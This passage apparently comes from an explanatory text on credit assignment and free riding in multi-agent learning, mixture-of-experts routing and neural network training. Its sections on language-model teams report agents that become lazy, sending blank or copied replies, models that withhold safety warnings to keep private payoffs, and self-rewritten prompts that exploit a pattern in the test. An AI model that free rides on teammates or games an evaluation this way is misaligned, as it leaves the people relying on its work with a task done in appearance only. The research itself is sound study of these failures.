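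Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(b, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all its possible actions b and πᵢ(b) is the probability that it chooses b. Suppose two learning agents run the greenhouse, the second is careful, and the first is careful half the time. The crop averages £850 over the first agent's two choices, so care earns it a credit of £350 and carelessness a credit of −£350. Unlike a difference reward, this needs neither a simulator nor a default action for comparison.

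Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft. With five soldiers on each side, COMA teams won 81 per cent of games. A similar method that used the same baseline for every agent won 71 per cent, and agents that learned separately won at most 63 per cent.

### How these methods compare now

Value decomposition is still a common benchmark. Its best-known successor, QMIX, replaces the sum with any rule under which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), QMIX was among the best methods in three StarCraft scenarios, while a newer method was among the best in six. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) found both QMIX and the simple sum notably weaker than newer methods on a later, less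 predictable version of the StarCraft test.

Decomposition also struggles when rewards are rare. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, instead had a language model judge each agent's moves separately. They told the model to assume that the teammate would do what was best for the team, so that agents would not learn to compensate for a lazy partner.

COMA's critic did badly in a direct test of whether it assigns credit correctly. For *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator in which eight agents fight a fire and any moment can be replayed with the same random events. Replaying a step without one agent's work shows how much burning that work prevented. Agents rewarded for the burning they prevented had an average burn score of 20.9 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for agents given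 a common reward. A COMA-style critic did no better than the common reward.

The critics predicted the team's results well, explaining about nine tenths of the variation, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying the fire to its end. A critic learns only from the action an agent took, so its values for the other 19 possible actions can be badly wrong even when it predicts the team's results well. However, even 256 replays of each action left too much noise to rank one agent's actions from best to worst. Critics may do better in tasks where luck matters less than it does in a spreading fire.

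### Laziness among language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and a second carries out the steps. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much the next message changed. As training went on, the second agent's influence fell towards zero, and it often sent blank replies or copied the plan.

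On a set of 500 problems, the pair's accuracy fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after it. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6 per cent. Average accuracy over seven tests was as follows:

| System | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.24% | 55.41% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
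| Two agents, trained with Zhang and colleagues' changes | 58.43% | 62.49% |

Training with ReMA helped a little on average, but one trained agent still did better than the lazy pair.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the laziness to a formula that divides each conversation's training signal by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the shorter one gets three times as much encouragement, and lazy replies tend to make conversations short. They argue that the formula also favours short conversations that fail, but each turn of a two-turn failure gets three times as much discouragement as each turn of a six-turn failure. The formula should therefore encourage laziness only when lazy conversations succeed.

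Removing the division did not fully solve the problem, so the researchers also rewarded steps that influenced what came next. On one set of competition problems, the full method scored 62.5 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent when the division was kept and 52.5 per cent without the reward for influence. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a misleading message can change the next one as much as a helpful message does.

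Neither agent had anything to gain by contributing little, because both received the same final reward and were the same language model with different instructions.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for the difference it makes. In their system, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. If the Solver would have been right alone, the Thinker gets no credit. With one training method, this reward did better than a common reward in 13 of 18 comparisons, with gains of 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the 500 problems. It also required extra computing, and on one test a model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 45 per cent.

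They also tried having each agent grade itself and its partner, and used the grades to shift a small part of the reward between them. This partly restores a divided reward, because an agent gains by overrating itself when the answer is right, although it takes more of the blame when the answer is wrong.

### Finding the agent behind a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested automatic methods for identifying which agent in a team caused a task to fail, and at which step. They used records of failures from 127 language-model systems. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

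They blamed the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose one agent writes a faulty program and another fails to notice the fault while testing it. Correcting either mistake would save the task, so the programmer gets the blame only because that mistake came first. If two agents each make a mistake that is enough to make the task fail, correcting one would not save the task, so neither gets the blame. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from defining blame, as it did with Coase's wall and chimney fires.

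Rerunning a task can show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the saved text of a conversation can be enough to restore a team of language models to an earlier point, so researchers can run the comparison that COMA only estimates. They can also replace or remove single messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies only one method in its survey that did this, and notes that the computation required grows with the number of messages and the length of the record.

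### A game in which warnings have a private cost

Dane Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* introduces the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, a test in which agents can gain by free riding. Two agents must each choose from several options whose values are visible. One of each agent's options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can use its turn either to answer a question of its own, which earns 0.35, or to learn its partner's unsafe option, at a query cost k, and post a warning.

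An agent earns 0.15 for choosing its own best safe option. If both choose correctly, the team earns a further 1, of which agent i receives a share αᵢ. To isolate one agent's incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner to send its warning and to choose correctly only if it received one. The agent's payoffs are then:

- 0.15 + αᵢ − k if it queries;
- 0.35 + 0.15 if it answers its own question.

An agent does better by querying when its share of the team's reward, αᵢ, exceeds 0.35 + k, where k is the query cost. If k is 0.10, for example, the agent's share must exceed 45 per cent.

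The shares must add up to 1, so both agents can reach the threshold only if 2(0.35 + k) ≤ 1, or k ≤ 0.15. But the team benefits from querying as long as k is below 0.30, because each agent gets 0.65 − k on average if both query and 0.35 if neither does. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, no division of the team's reward makes both agents willing to query, as one would expect from Holmström's theorem. When k is lower, a fair division works because the agents cannot reduce their effort slightly.

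### How the models chose

Malenfant gave five models 3,015 decisions each, covering nine query costs from 0 to 0.40 and a range of shares. The prompts showed the private payoff from each action. For each cost, he estimated the share at which a model began to query more than half the time and compared it with the predicted share.

| Model | Average error in threshold | Queries 0.05 below threshold | Queries at threshold | Queries 0.05 above threshold | Queries whenever they reduced its own payoff |
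|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None found | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | None found | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron followed their private payoffs almost exactly. Fable paid for the warning in 97.9 per cent of the cases where doing so cost it more than it gained. It usually acknowledged the loss in its written reasons and said that preventing an unsafe choice mattered more. All five models correctly answered at least 99.7 per cent of questions about the payoffs, so poor arithmetic does not explain the differences.

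Opus's small error is misleading on its own. Just below the threshold, Opus usually kept the private reward, but further below, where querying meant giving up more, it often queried for the warning anyway.

When the models played the whole game together, with equal shares and a query cost of 0.10, Sol's teams succeeded every time and Opus's 77.8 per cent of the time. Fable queried only 26.7 per cent of the time and its teams never succeeded, although about half of its replies also broke the required format. Its near-perfect record with a scripted partner did not carry over to this game, where the partner's behaviour was uncertain.

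Uncertainty about a partner matters because a warning earns the team reward only if every other agent does its part. With equal shares and two agents, querying earns an agent more than answering its own question only if its partner queries more than 90 per cent of the time. With ten agents, each of the other nine has to query about 98.8 per cent of the time. Opus's query rate fell from 90.0 per cent in teams of two to 14.7 per cent in teams of ten. Sol's rate in teams of ten was still 96.0 per cent, even though an agent whose nine partners query at that rate would earn more by answering its own question.

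### Prompts that make querying unnecessary

Malenfant also tried GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores, then rewrites its own instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and Muse's new instructions were to avoid it and take the next best.

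This is a shortcut rather than free riding, because the whole team gains. Two agents who query and choose correctly score 0.55 each on average, while two who guess correctly can also answer their own questions and so score 1.

To test whether the instructions relied on the pattern, Malenfant froze them and changed which options were unsafe. He either removed the link between value and danger or reversed it, so that the option with the lowest value was unsafe. The figures show team success, with query rates in brackets:

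| Muse's instructions | Original pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 22.2% (51.1%) | 89.1% (86.7%) | 100% (85.2%) |
| After GEPA | 100% (0.3%) | 12.5% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| After CREDIT | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The last row comes from Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, which rewards queries for the difference they make. It creates four versions of each training problem that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It then replays each version with and without an agent's query.

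Suppose both agents query and succeed, for a team score of 0.55. If one agent answers its own question instead of querying and its partner picks the unsafe option, the score falls to 0.20, so the query was worth 0.35. If the partner guesses correctly without a warning, the score rises to 0.775, so the query was worth −0.225. CREDIT rewards the agent only if it queried in all four versions. The reward is the lowest of the four values, or zero if that is negative. CREDIT first trains querying, warning and using warnings separately, because a good query earns nothing if the partner ignores the warning.

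CREDIT's instructions also made Opus query every time, which was sometimes wasteful. Under the reversed pattern, an agent can just take the option with the highest value. Opus achieved 100 per cent success there with its original instructions and almost no queries, and none of the queries it made under CREDIT's instructions improved on the best alternative available without querying. Smaller models still had trouble using what they learned. OLMo-7B queried 99.0 per cent of the time after CREDIT, but its teams succeeded only 42.2 per cent of the time under the original pattern.

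### Assigned payoffs and ordinary use

Malenfant created the conflict of interest by assigning each agent a private payoff. When Sol declined to warn its partner, it was following the objective in its instructions, so the result does not show that Sol would neglect a teammate if it had no such objective. Fable's choices show that a model may refuse to free ride even when its assigned payoff favours free riding.

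In ordinary use, agents rarely receive a stated share of a team's success, but a developer can create a similar conflict by accident. Suppose several coding agents split a score for the finished program, and each loses points for the computing time it uses. Their position is similar to that of the learning units that received half the price and paid for their own care, so they may learn to skip checking one another's code.

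The developer can test for this by removing the penalty and giving every agent the full team score during training. If the agents start checking each other's work, the payoffs were probably the cause. If an agent still stays idle, as in ReMA, the training signal is more likely the cause, and the developer should look for a bias towards short conversations or measure what each agent adds. An idle agent may also have nothing useful to do. Li and colleagues found that in some pairings the Solver did better alone, so the best solution in those cases is to remove the Thinker.

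## Unused experts in mixture-of-experts networks

A mixture-of-experts network contains many subnetworks, called experts, and is designed to run only a few of them on each token (a word or part of a word), leaving most of the network idle. It can therefore store a great deal without using all of it at every step. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The model runs 16 of its 896 experts at a time.

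A small component called the router does the picking. It gives every expert a score for the token x, and the K experts with the highest scores process it. The layer's output is a weighted sum over those experts,

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the weight gᵢ depends on its score. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects. They start with random settings and become different from one another during training.

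### How experts fall out of use

Some experts may hardly ever run, which wastes the hardware that holds them and leaves them untrained. Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a self-perpetuating cycle behind this, known as expert collapse:

1. By chance, the router scores one expert slightly higher than the others on most tokens.
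2. That expert processes most of the tokens.
3. Training changes only the experts that processed a token, so the leading expert improves fastest.
4. Because its outputs are now better, training raises its scores further.
5. It receives still more tokens, while the others stay much as they were.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show why the router does not correct this by itself. If C is the network's error on a token, the effect of expert j's score on that error is

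∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − y) if expert j ran, and 0 if it did not.

Here ∇C is the direction in which a change in the layer's output would raise the error. The router learns to prefer a chosen expert whose output is better than the mixture. An unchosen expert produces no output to compare, so its score gets no correction.

A neglected expert can recover slowly even if every expert runs on every token. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses routers that turn scores into probabilities with softmax, the usual formula, under which small probabilities barely respond to training. In the paper's model, if there are two experts and the neglected one has a constant advantage, climbing back to a probability of 50 per cent takes about 8 times as long from 1 per cent as from 10 per cent, and about 76 times as long from 0.1 per cent as from 10 per cent.

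### Ways to balance the load

The most common remedy adds a penalty, called an auxiliary loss, to the error that training minimises. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give it as

N × (f₁P₁ + … + f_N P_N),

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If the router uses four experts evenly, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert takes every token with an average probability of 97 per cent, the penalty is 4 × 0.97, or about 3.9. The shares come from counting and have no gradient, so training reduces the penalty by lowering the probabilities of busy experts.

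A designer also has to choose the penalty's weight. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that too little weight allowed collapse and too much made the model worse at predicting text.

Capacity limits directly restrict how many tokens each expert can take. If 1,000 tokens go to four experts, one expert per token, an even share is 250. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that designers commonly let an expert take twice its even share, here 500. Any further tokens go to the next-best expert with room or skip the experts. Reserving twice the even share wastes at least half of the capacity, and two experts could still take every token while the other two learned nothing.

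Expert-choice routing reverses the selection by having each expert take a fixed number of tokens, those that score highest for it, so the loads are exactly equal. But a language model must learn to predict each token from earlier ones only, and expert-choice routing makes a token's experts depend on later tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two per token on average, could leak more than 50 bits of information per token, enough to identify the next one. The model could learn to rely on this information in training, but it would not have it when writing new text.

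Another approach is to look for the balanced assignment with the highest total score. Suppose two experts, A and B, have four tokens to process, one expert per token:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Score lost by moving to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Without balancing, A gets all four tokens and the total score is 3.0. The best even split moves tokens 3 and 4 to B, for a total of 2.7. BASE layers, a 2021 method, looks for such splits with an auction, which raises the price of an oversubscribed expert until enough tokens have a higher score, minus price, with another expert. The method stops the auction early to save time, but Han and Zhong still advise against using the method because the network would have to run many steps in every expert layer for every batch of data.

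Wang and colleagues instead spread the adjustment over all of training. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero, and the router picks the K experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. After each batch, the method subtracts a small amount u, usually 0.001, from the bias of every expert that received more than an even share of tokens, and adds u to the bias of every expert that received less. If the scores in the example stayed fixed, token 4 would move to B after about 50 batches and token 3 after about 100. The loads would then be equal and the biases would stop changing. The bias affects only which experts run. Their weights in the output still depend on the original scores, and balancing adds nothing to the gradient.

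In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 72 per cent above an even share with an auxiliary loss and 4 per cent above it with the bias. Replacing the auxiliary loss with the bias also lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 9.56 to 9.50. In a model with three billion parameters, the same change cut the excess load from 52 to 4 per cent and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92.

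DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, combined this method with a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), though people sometimes describe it as having no auxiliary loss. Its 1.6-trillion-parameter successor combines the two in the same way, but in the first few layers a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a modified bias update in a 400-billion-parameter model.

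Kimi K3 computes its biases with Quantile Balancing, which doesn't adjust them in small steps. Kimi (2026) says the method removes a sensitive setting. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*. It measures how far each token's score for an expert lies from the cutoff for selection, then sets the expert's bias so that an equal share of tokens clears the cutoff.

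### Balance against specialisation

Forcing every expert to do the same amount of work can stop them from specialising. Large models train on many processors at once, and each processor may see only a few passages at a time. If those passages are all computer code, an auxiliary loss calculated on that processor pushes the router to spread code over every expert. Qiu and colleagues instead pooled the counts from many processors, so that one expert could take mostly code as long as others took mostly something else:

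| Model size | Perplexity, balanced over 4–16 passages | Perplexity, balanced over 128–512 | Maths score, 4–16 passages | Maths score, 128–512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 7.35 | 7.20 | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| 15 billion | 5.78 | 5.60 | 48.1% | 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 5.86 | 5.78 | 42.1% | 46.3% |

Many experts also specialised when counts were pooled, each running on more than 20 per cent of maths tokens, whereas no expert exceeded 15 per cent without pooling. The bias method had the same weakness, and in a shorter training run pooling reduced its perplexity in the smallest model from 8.52 to 8.08.

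The improvement could also have come from the more precise count that larger batches give. To test this, Qiu and colleagues calculated the shares from a small random sample of tokens drawn from all the processors. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with full pooling and well below the 8.167 without it. The variety of the text therefore mattered much more than the number of tokens.

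Han and Zhong also found a trade-off between even loads and prediction error when they trained 216 models with a billion parameters each and compared the best from each method. The auxiliary loss gave the most even loads but the highest error, 3.690, compared with 3.654 for the original bias method. A version whose bias steps shrink over time had the lowest error, 3.646, but the least even loads.

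Uneven loads within a small batch slow training, because processors with less work must wait for the busiest one. Neitemeier and colleagues tested a correction for this in a model with 256 experts. After 100 billion tokens of training, the correction had reduced the busiest expert's excess load within a small batch from 5.4 to 3.5 times an even share, but prediction error was about 2 per cent higher. After 500 billion tokens, the correction still made the loads more even, and average test accuracy was 48.6 per cent with it and 48.3 per cent without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

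### Why an idle expert is not a shirker

An idle expert fails the four-condition test for moral hazard inside an agent because the developer pays the electricity cost of running it, so the expert saves nothing by being idle. The router selects which experts run, and training adjusts those experts to reduce the network's error, not to attract or avoid tokens. No sharing rule would therefore bring an idle expert back into use.

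An unused expert is more like a neighbour whom Ada never hires. Suppose Ada can employ two of eight neighbours each day and always picks Ben and Dan, because they did best in the first week. She could watch every minute of their work and still not learn whether one of the other six would now do better. Likewise, backpropagation computes how each chosen expert affected the network's error, but it provides no evidence about the experts that were left out.

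Yoon and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained models. They took correct solutions to hard maths problems and, for each token, reran one layer with 32 other sets of experts, each the same size as the router's choice. They compared the probability each set gave to the solution's next token. In the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, 79 per cent of tokens were easy, and almost any set predicted them well. On the hardest 7 per cent, the router's choice gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2 per cent, and the best set gave it 60.6 per cent. The router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time.

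The gap of 20.4 points exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because it compares one choice with the best of 33 sets, picked in hindsight. On hard tokens, the router did only slightly better than chance. Its choice was among the top ten sets 37 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random choice.

Yoon and colleagues also retrained the last layer's router to prefer sets of experts that had done better, but left the experts themselves unchanged. This altered less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, yet two models did slightly better on competition maths problems. Some of the errors therefore came from choosing the wrong experts rather than a lack of good ones.

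Load balancing supplies part of the missing evidence by giving neglected experts more tokens. But an auxiliary loss or a bias responds only to each expert's total load, which can show that an expert is underused but not which tokens it would handle well. Finding that out requires running the expert on those tokens. Trying one alternative set of experts for every token would double the expert computation in that layer, and measuring the effect on the network's error would also require rerunning all the later layers.

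Such a trial would also underrate an expert that has had little training, since it measures what the expert can do now, not what it could learn. Balancing has an advantage here because it also trains the expert. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) finds a related trade-off in theory. Running fewer experts at once makes it easier to tell their effects apart on a given input, but changes how much can be learned about each expert from the data across all inputs.

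### The bias as a price

Economists would recognise the bias as a price with its sign reversed. Han and Zhong show that it is the dual variable, or shadow price, of the rule that each expert takes an even share. A shadow price is the amount by which the best total would rise if a limit were one unit looser. In the example with four tokens, suppose B has room for any that A cannot take:

| Most tokens A can take | Best total score | Price of A relative to B |
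|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | None needed |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

At a price of 0.3, tokens 1 and 2 still do better with A, and tokens 3 and 4 do better with B, so the router can assign each token separately and still reach the best even split. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that suitable biases always exist, apart from ties, if the scores are fixed and the tokens divide evenly. The bias update finds them much as a market would, by raising the price of experts in excess demand. Han and Zhong prove that, with fixed scores and small enough steps, each expert's load eventually stays within N − 1 tokens of its target. In their models, that would be 63 tokens out of about 24,600.

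This interpretation explains the method better than a comparison with wages does, because the price only affects where tokens are routed. The network subtracts the price from a score, and no expert receives it, so there is no budget to balance and no expert gains from a high price.

Whether the bias reflects real scarcity depends on the hardware. If A could process all four tokens without delaying anything, moving two of them would lower the total score by 0.3 and save nothing. The designer chooses the even share as a target, and the bias enforces it whether or not capacity is short. The target may still be worthwhile because tokens 3 and 4 would train B, but the bias leaves out that benefit, since it depends only on current scores.

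Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PMR*, use explicit "congestion prices", which rise when an expert's load is well above an even share. Unlike the usual bias, these prices also affect how much each chosen expert counts in the output. Average accuracy on seven tests was 1.45 to 2.65 percentage points higher than with ordinary routers. The design also changes how the router matches tokens to experts, so the prices may not be the cause of the improvement.

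Prices can lead to the best use of capacity only if the router's scores are right. In an ordinary market, buyers who try a product and dislike it stop paying for it. Here, an expert's price depends on how many tokens it receives, not on how well it handles them. If the router wrongly scores B at 0.3 for token 1, it will still send that token to A even when the price balances the loads perfectly.

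## Whether parts of a gradient-trained network can shirk

Most neural networks run every part on every example, so they don't have the gap in evidence that leaves some experts unused. Backpropagation can then calculate how each weight (the adjustable number on a connection) affects the loss, which measures the whole network's error. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new examples.

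Holmström proved that a team that divides its output among its members cannot pay each of them the full marginal effect of their work. Backpropagation can assign every weight its full marginal effect on the loss, because these effects are not shares of a fixed total.

### Exact credit for an inseparable output

Take a network with two weights whose output is their product, y = w₁w₂. The correct output is 12 and the loss is (12 − y)²/2. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 5, the output is 10 and the loss is 2. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards:

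1. Raising the output lowers the loss at a rate of 2, the size of the error.
2. Raising w₁ raises the output at a rate of 5, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 5 = 10.
3. Raising w₂ raises the output at a rate of 2, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4.

If training raises each weight by a hundredth of its rate, the weights become 2.1 and 5.04. The output rises to 10.58 and the loss falls by half, to 1.00.

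This is team production in Alchian and Demsetz's sense, because each weight matters more when the other is larger. Nobody can say how much of the output of 10 belongs to w₁, because setting either weight to zero loses all of it, so the two marginal contributions add up to 20. Training doesn't require dividing the output between the weights, since it uses only the two rates, which are exact. In a large network, a single backward pass gives the rate for every weight, whereas units that learn from a broadcast reward must estimate their effects from a noisy score.

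The rates are exact only for small changes to one weight at a time. If both weights are 0, both rates are 0, because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Training would then stay at a loss of 72, although raising both weights together would reduce it. The couple who share their money can get stuck in the same way when both are careless.

### Why a weight has nothing to gain

The four-condition test for moral hazard inside an agent suggests a simple argument that a network's weights cannot shirk:

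1. Weights have no costs or aims of their own.
2. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, can read all of them.
3. The optimiser sets the weights directly. Ada has to give Ben a reason to open the vents, but an optimiser changes a weight much as she would turn a thermostat.

Any one of these would rule out moral hazard if it held for every part of the network.

Weight decay, a common method that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, may seem to contradict the claim that weights have no costs. In the example, the penalty could be w₁²/2 + w₂²/2, which has the same form as the cost of effort in the earlier team of ten. With this penalty, training settles at an output of 11 instead of 12, which looks like slight shirking.

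But the penalty is part of the loss that the whole network minimises. An output of 11 gives a total loss of 11.5, the lowest possible, while an output of 12 would give 12. The designer chose a loss that trades accuracy against small weights, and training found the best compromise.

### Gradient starvation

Networks often fail to learn useful features when easier ones already give the right answers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) described one cause, which it called gradient starvation. When a network learns one feature quickly, it soon classifies most examples correctly using that feature alone. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, so the network learns other features slowly or not at all.

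With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong answer. An example where that probability is 50 per cent contributes about 75 times as much as one where it is 0.67 per cent. If the network can get to 0.67 per cent using colour alone, very little gradient is left for it to learn to use shape.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points on a plane. When a narrow vertical gap separated the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned to use only the horizontal position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to close the gap, the network used the vertical position as well. While the gap was open, training for longer, adding weight decay or changing the optimiser did not make the network use both.

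The paper also proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the result describes the end of training and does not show that gradients shrink during training.

In a larger experiment, networks had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. A standard network scored 23.7 per cent on the test, worse than guessing. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident because of colour alone, raised the score to 68.4 per cent. A network trained without colour scored 73.0 per cent. The researchers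 chose the penalty's strength using the test images, so the result shows that the penalty can work but not that a designer could set it correctly in advance.

A free rider leaves work undone even though it would help the team, but here learning the digits' shapes would hardly have improved the training loss, because colour already gave the right answer for most images. The mistake is using the training loss to measure performance on new images, much as Ada would be mistaken to pay by the flower when she wants tomatoes. If new images resemble the training images, ignoring weaker features can help, because it keeps the network from learning accidental patterns.

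The choice of optimiser also affects the order in which a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral descent on a simple linear network. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, while spectral descent learns them all at the same speed. The loss is the same in both cases, so different incentives cannot explain the difference. Learning all the patterns at once may also make the network rely more on misleading ones.

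A network may also learn information that it doesn't use in its answers. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits joined to pictures of vehicles, either of which was enough to identify the class. The networks answered entirely from the digits, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this test, examined the strongest components of what networks had learned, and found that the networks generally had picked up information about the vehicles.

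### Lazy encoders

Networks that combine pictures and sound usually have a separate encoder for each, which turns the raw input into features. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, found that encoders trained together learn less than encoders trained alone, and called this "modality laziness". To measure it, they froze each encoder after training and tested how well a simple classifier could use its features. They tried five ways of training encoders together on two collections of video clips:

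| Encoder | Simplest joint method | Best joint method | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, clips with sound | 15.6% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| Sound, clips with sound | 43.4% | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| Pictures, clips of actions | 75.7% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Movement, clips of actions | 48.1% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Every encoder did worse after joint training, and the gap was largest for the picture encoder in the first collection and the movement encoder in the second. With one joint method, the movement encoder reached only 7.7 per cent.

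Du and colleagues explain the result with a model in which networks learn the most predictive features first and stop when they make no errors on the training data. Suppose a picture encoder needs five features to reach that point alone and a sound encoder needs four. Trained together, they learn at most four features in total, although they would have learned nine separately. The features they didn't learn might have helped with new clips.

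The picture encoder has no effort to save, and its gradient reflects the full marginal effect of each of its weights. Once the training errors are gone, that effect is close to zero, and would remain so even if the encoder were given ten times as much credit. Du and colleagues instead train each encoder alone, then either average the two encoders' predictions or train a joint network to reproduce the separately learned features. They recommend averaging only when the two inputs add little to each other, because joint training can find patterns that neither encoder would find alone. For some kinds of clip, the joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two separate networks' accuracies.

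Researchers still disagree about how evenly encoders should contribute. *MSCR* (2026) argues that relying on one input makes it harder for a network to find information that only a combination of inputs reveals, and reports better results from a method that encourages the network both to balance its inputs and to combine them. But *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) argues that equal learning is not the best target. *PDMP* (2026) agrees, and gives the example of a dataset of emotional speech, where faces predict the emotion better than voices do. Ordinary networks often rely too much on the voices, and balancing the two still gives the faces too little weight. An encoder that contributes less than its partner may therefore be contributing as much as it should.

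### Units that depend on one another

Hidden units can also fit the training data by correcting each other's mistakes. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, call this co-adaptation. A co-adapted unit is useful only alongside several specific others, so it can look like a worker who relies on colleagues to correct mistakes.

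Suppose two units should together produce 10. Outputs of 60 and −50 add up to 10, as do 5 and 5, so the loss is the same for both pairs. But the first pair is fragile, because a new example that disturbs one large output throws off the total.

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to discourage such combinations. It randomly leaves out half the hidden units on each training example. In the example with two units, each may be present or absent, giving four equally likely cases. The average squared error is 1,550 for outputs of 60 and −50, but 37.5 for 5 and 5. With dropout, a unit has to be useful with many different sets of partners. The Shapley value similarly averages a member's contribution over different groups, but dropout uses the average to change the units instead of paying them.

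On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and leaving out a fifth of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110. The networks trained with dropout also used a different method of limiting the size of the weights, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement. Dropout also works like averaging the predictions of many networks, which would reduce errors even if co-adaptation had never been a problem. The more direct evidence that dropout reduces co-adaptation is that the features learned with it looked like simple pen strokes, while those learned without it were hard to interpret.

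Co-adaptation arises because many combinations of weights can fit a small training set almost perfectly. Neither unit in the example gains anything from the fragile combination.

### When training is a game

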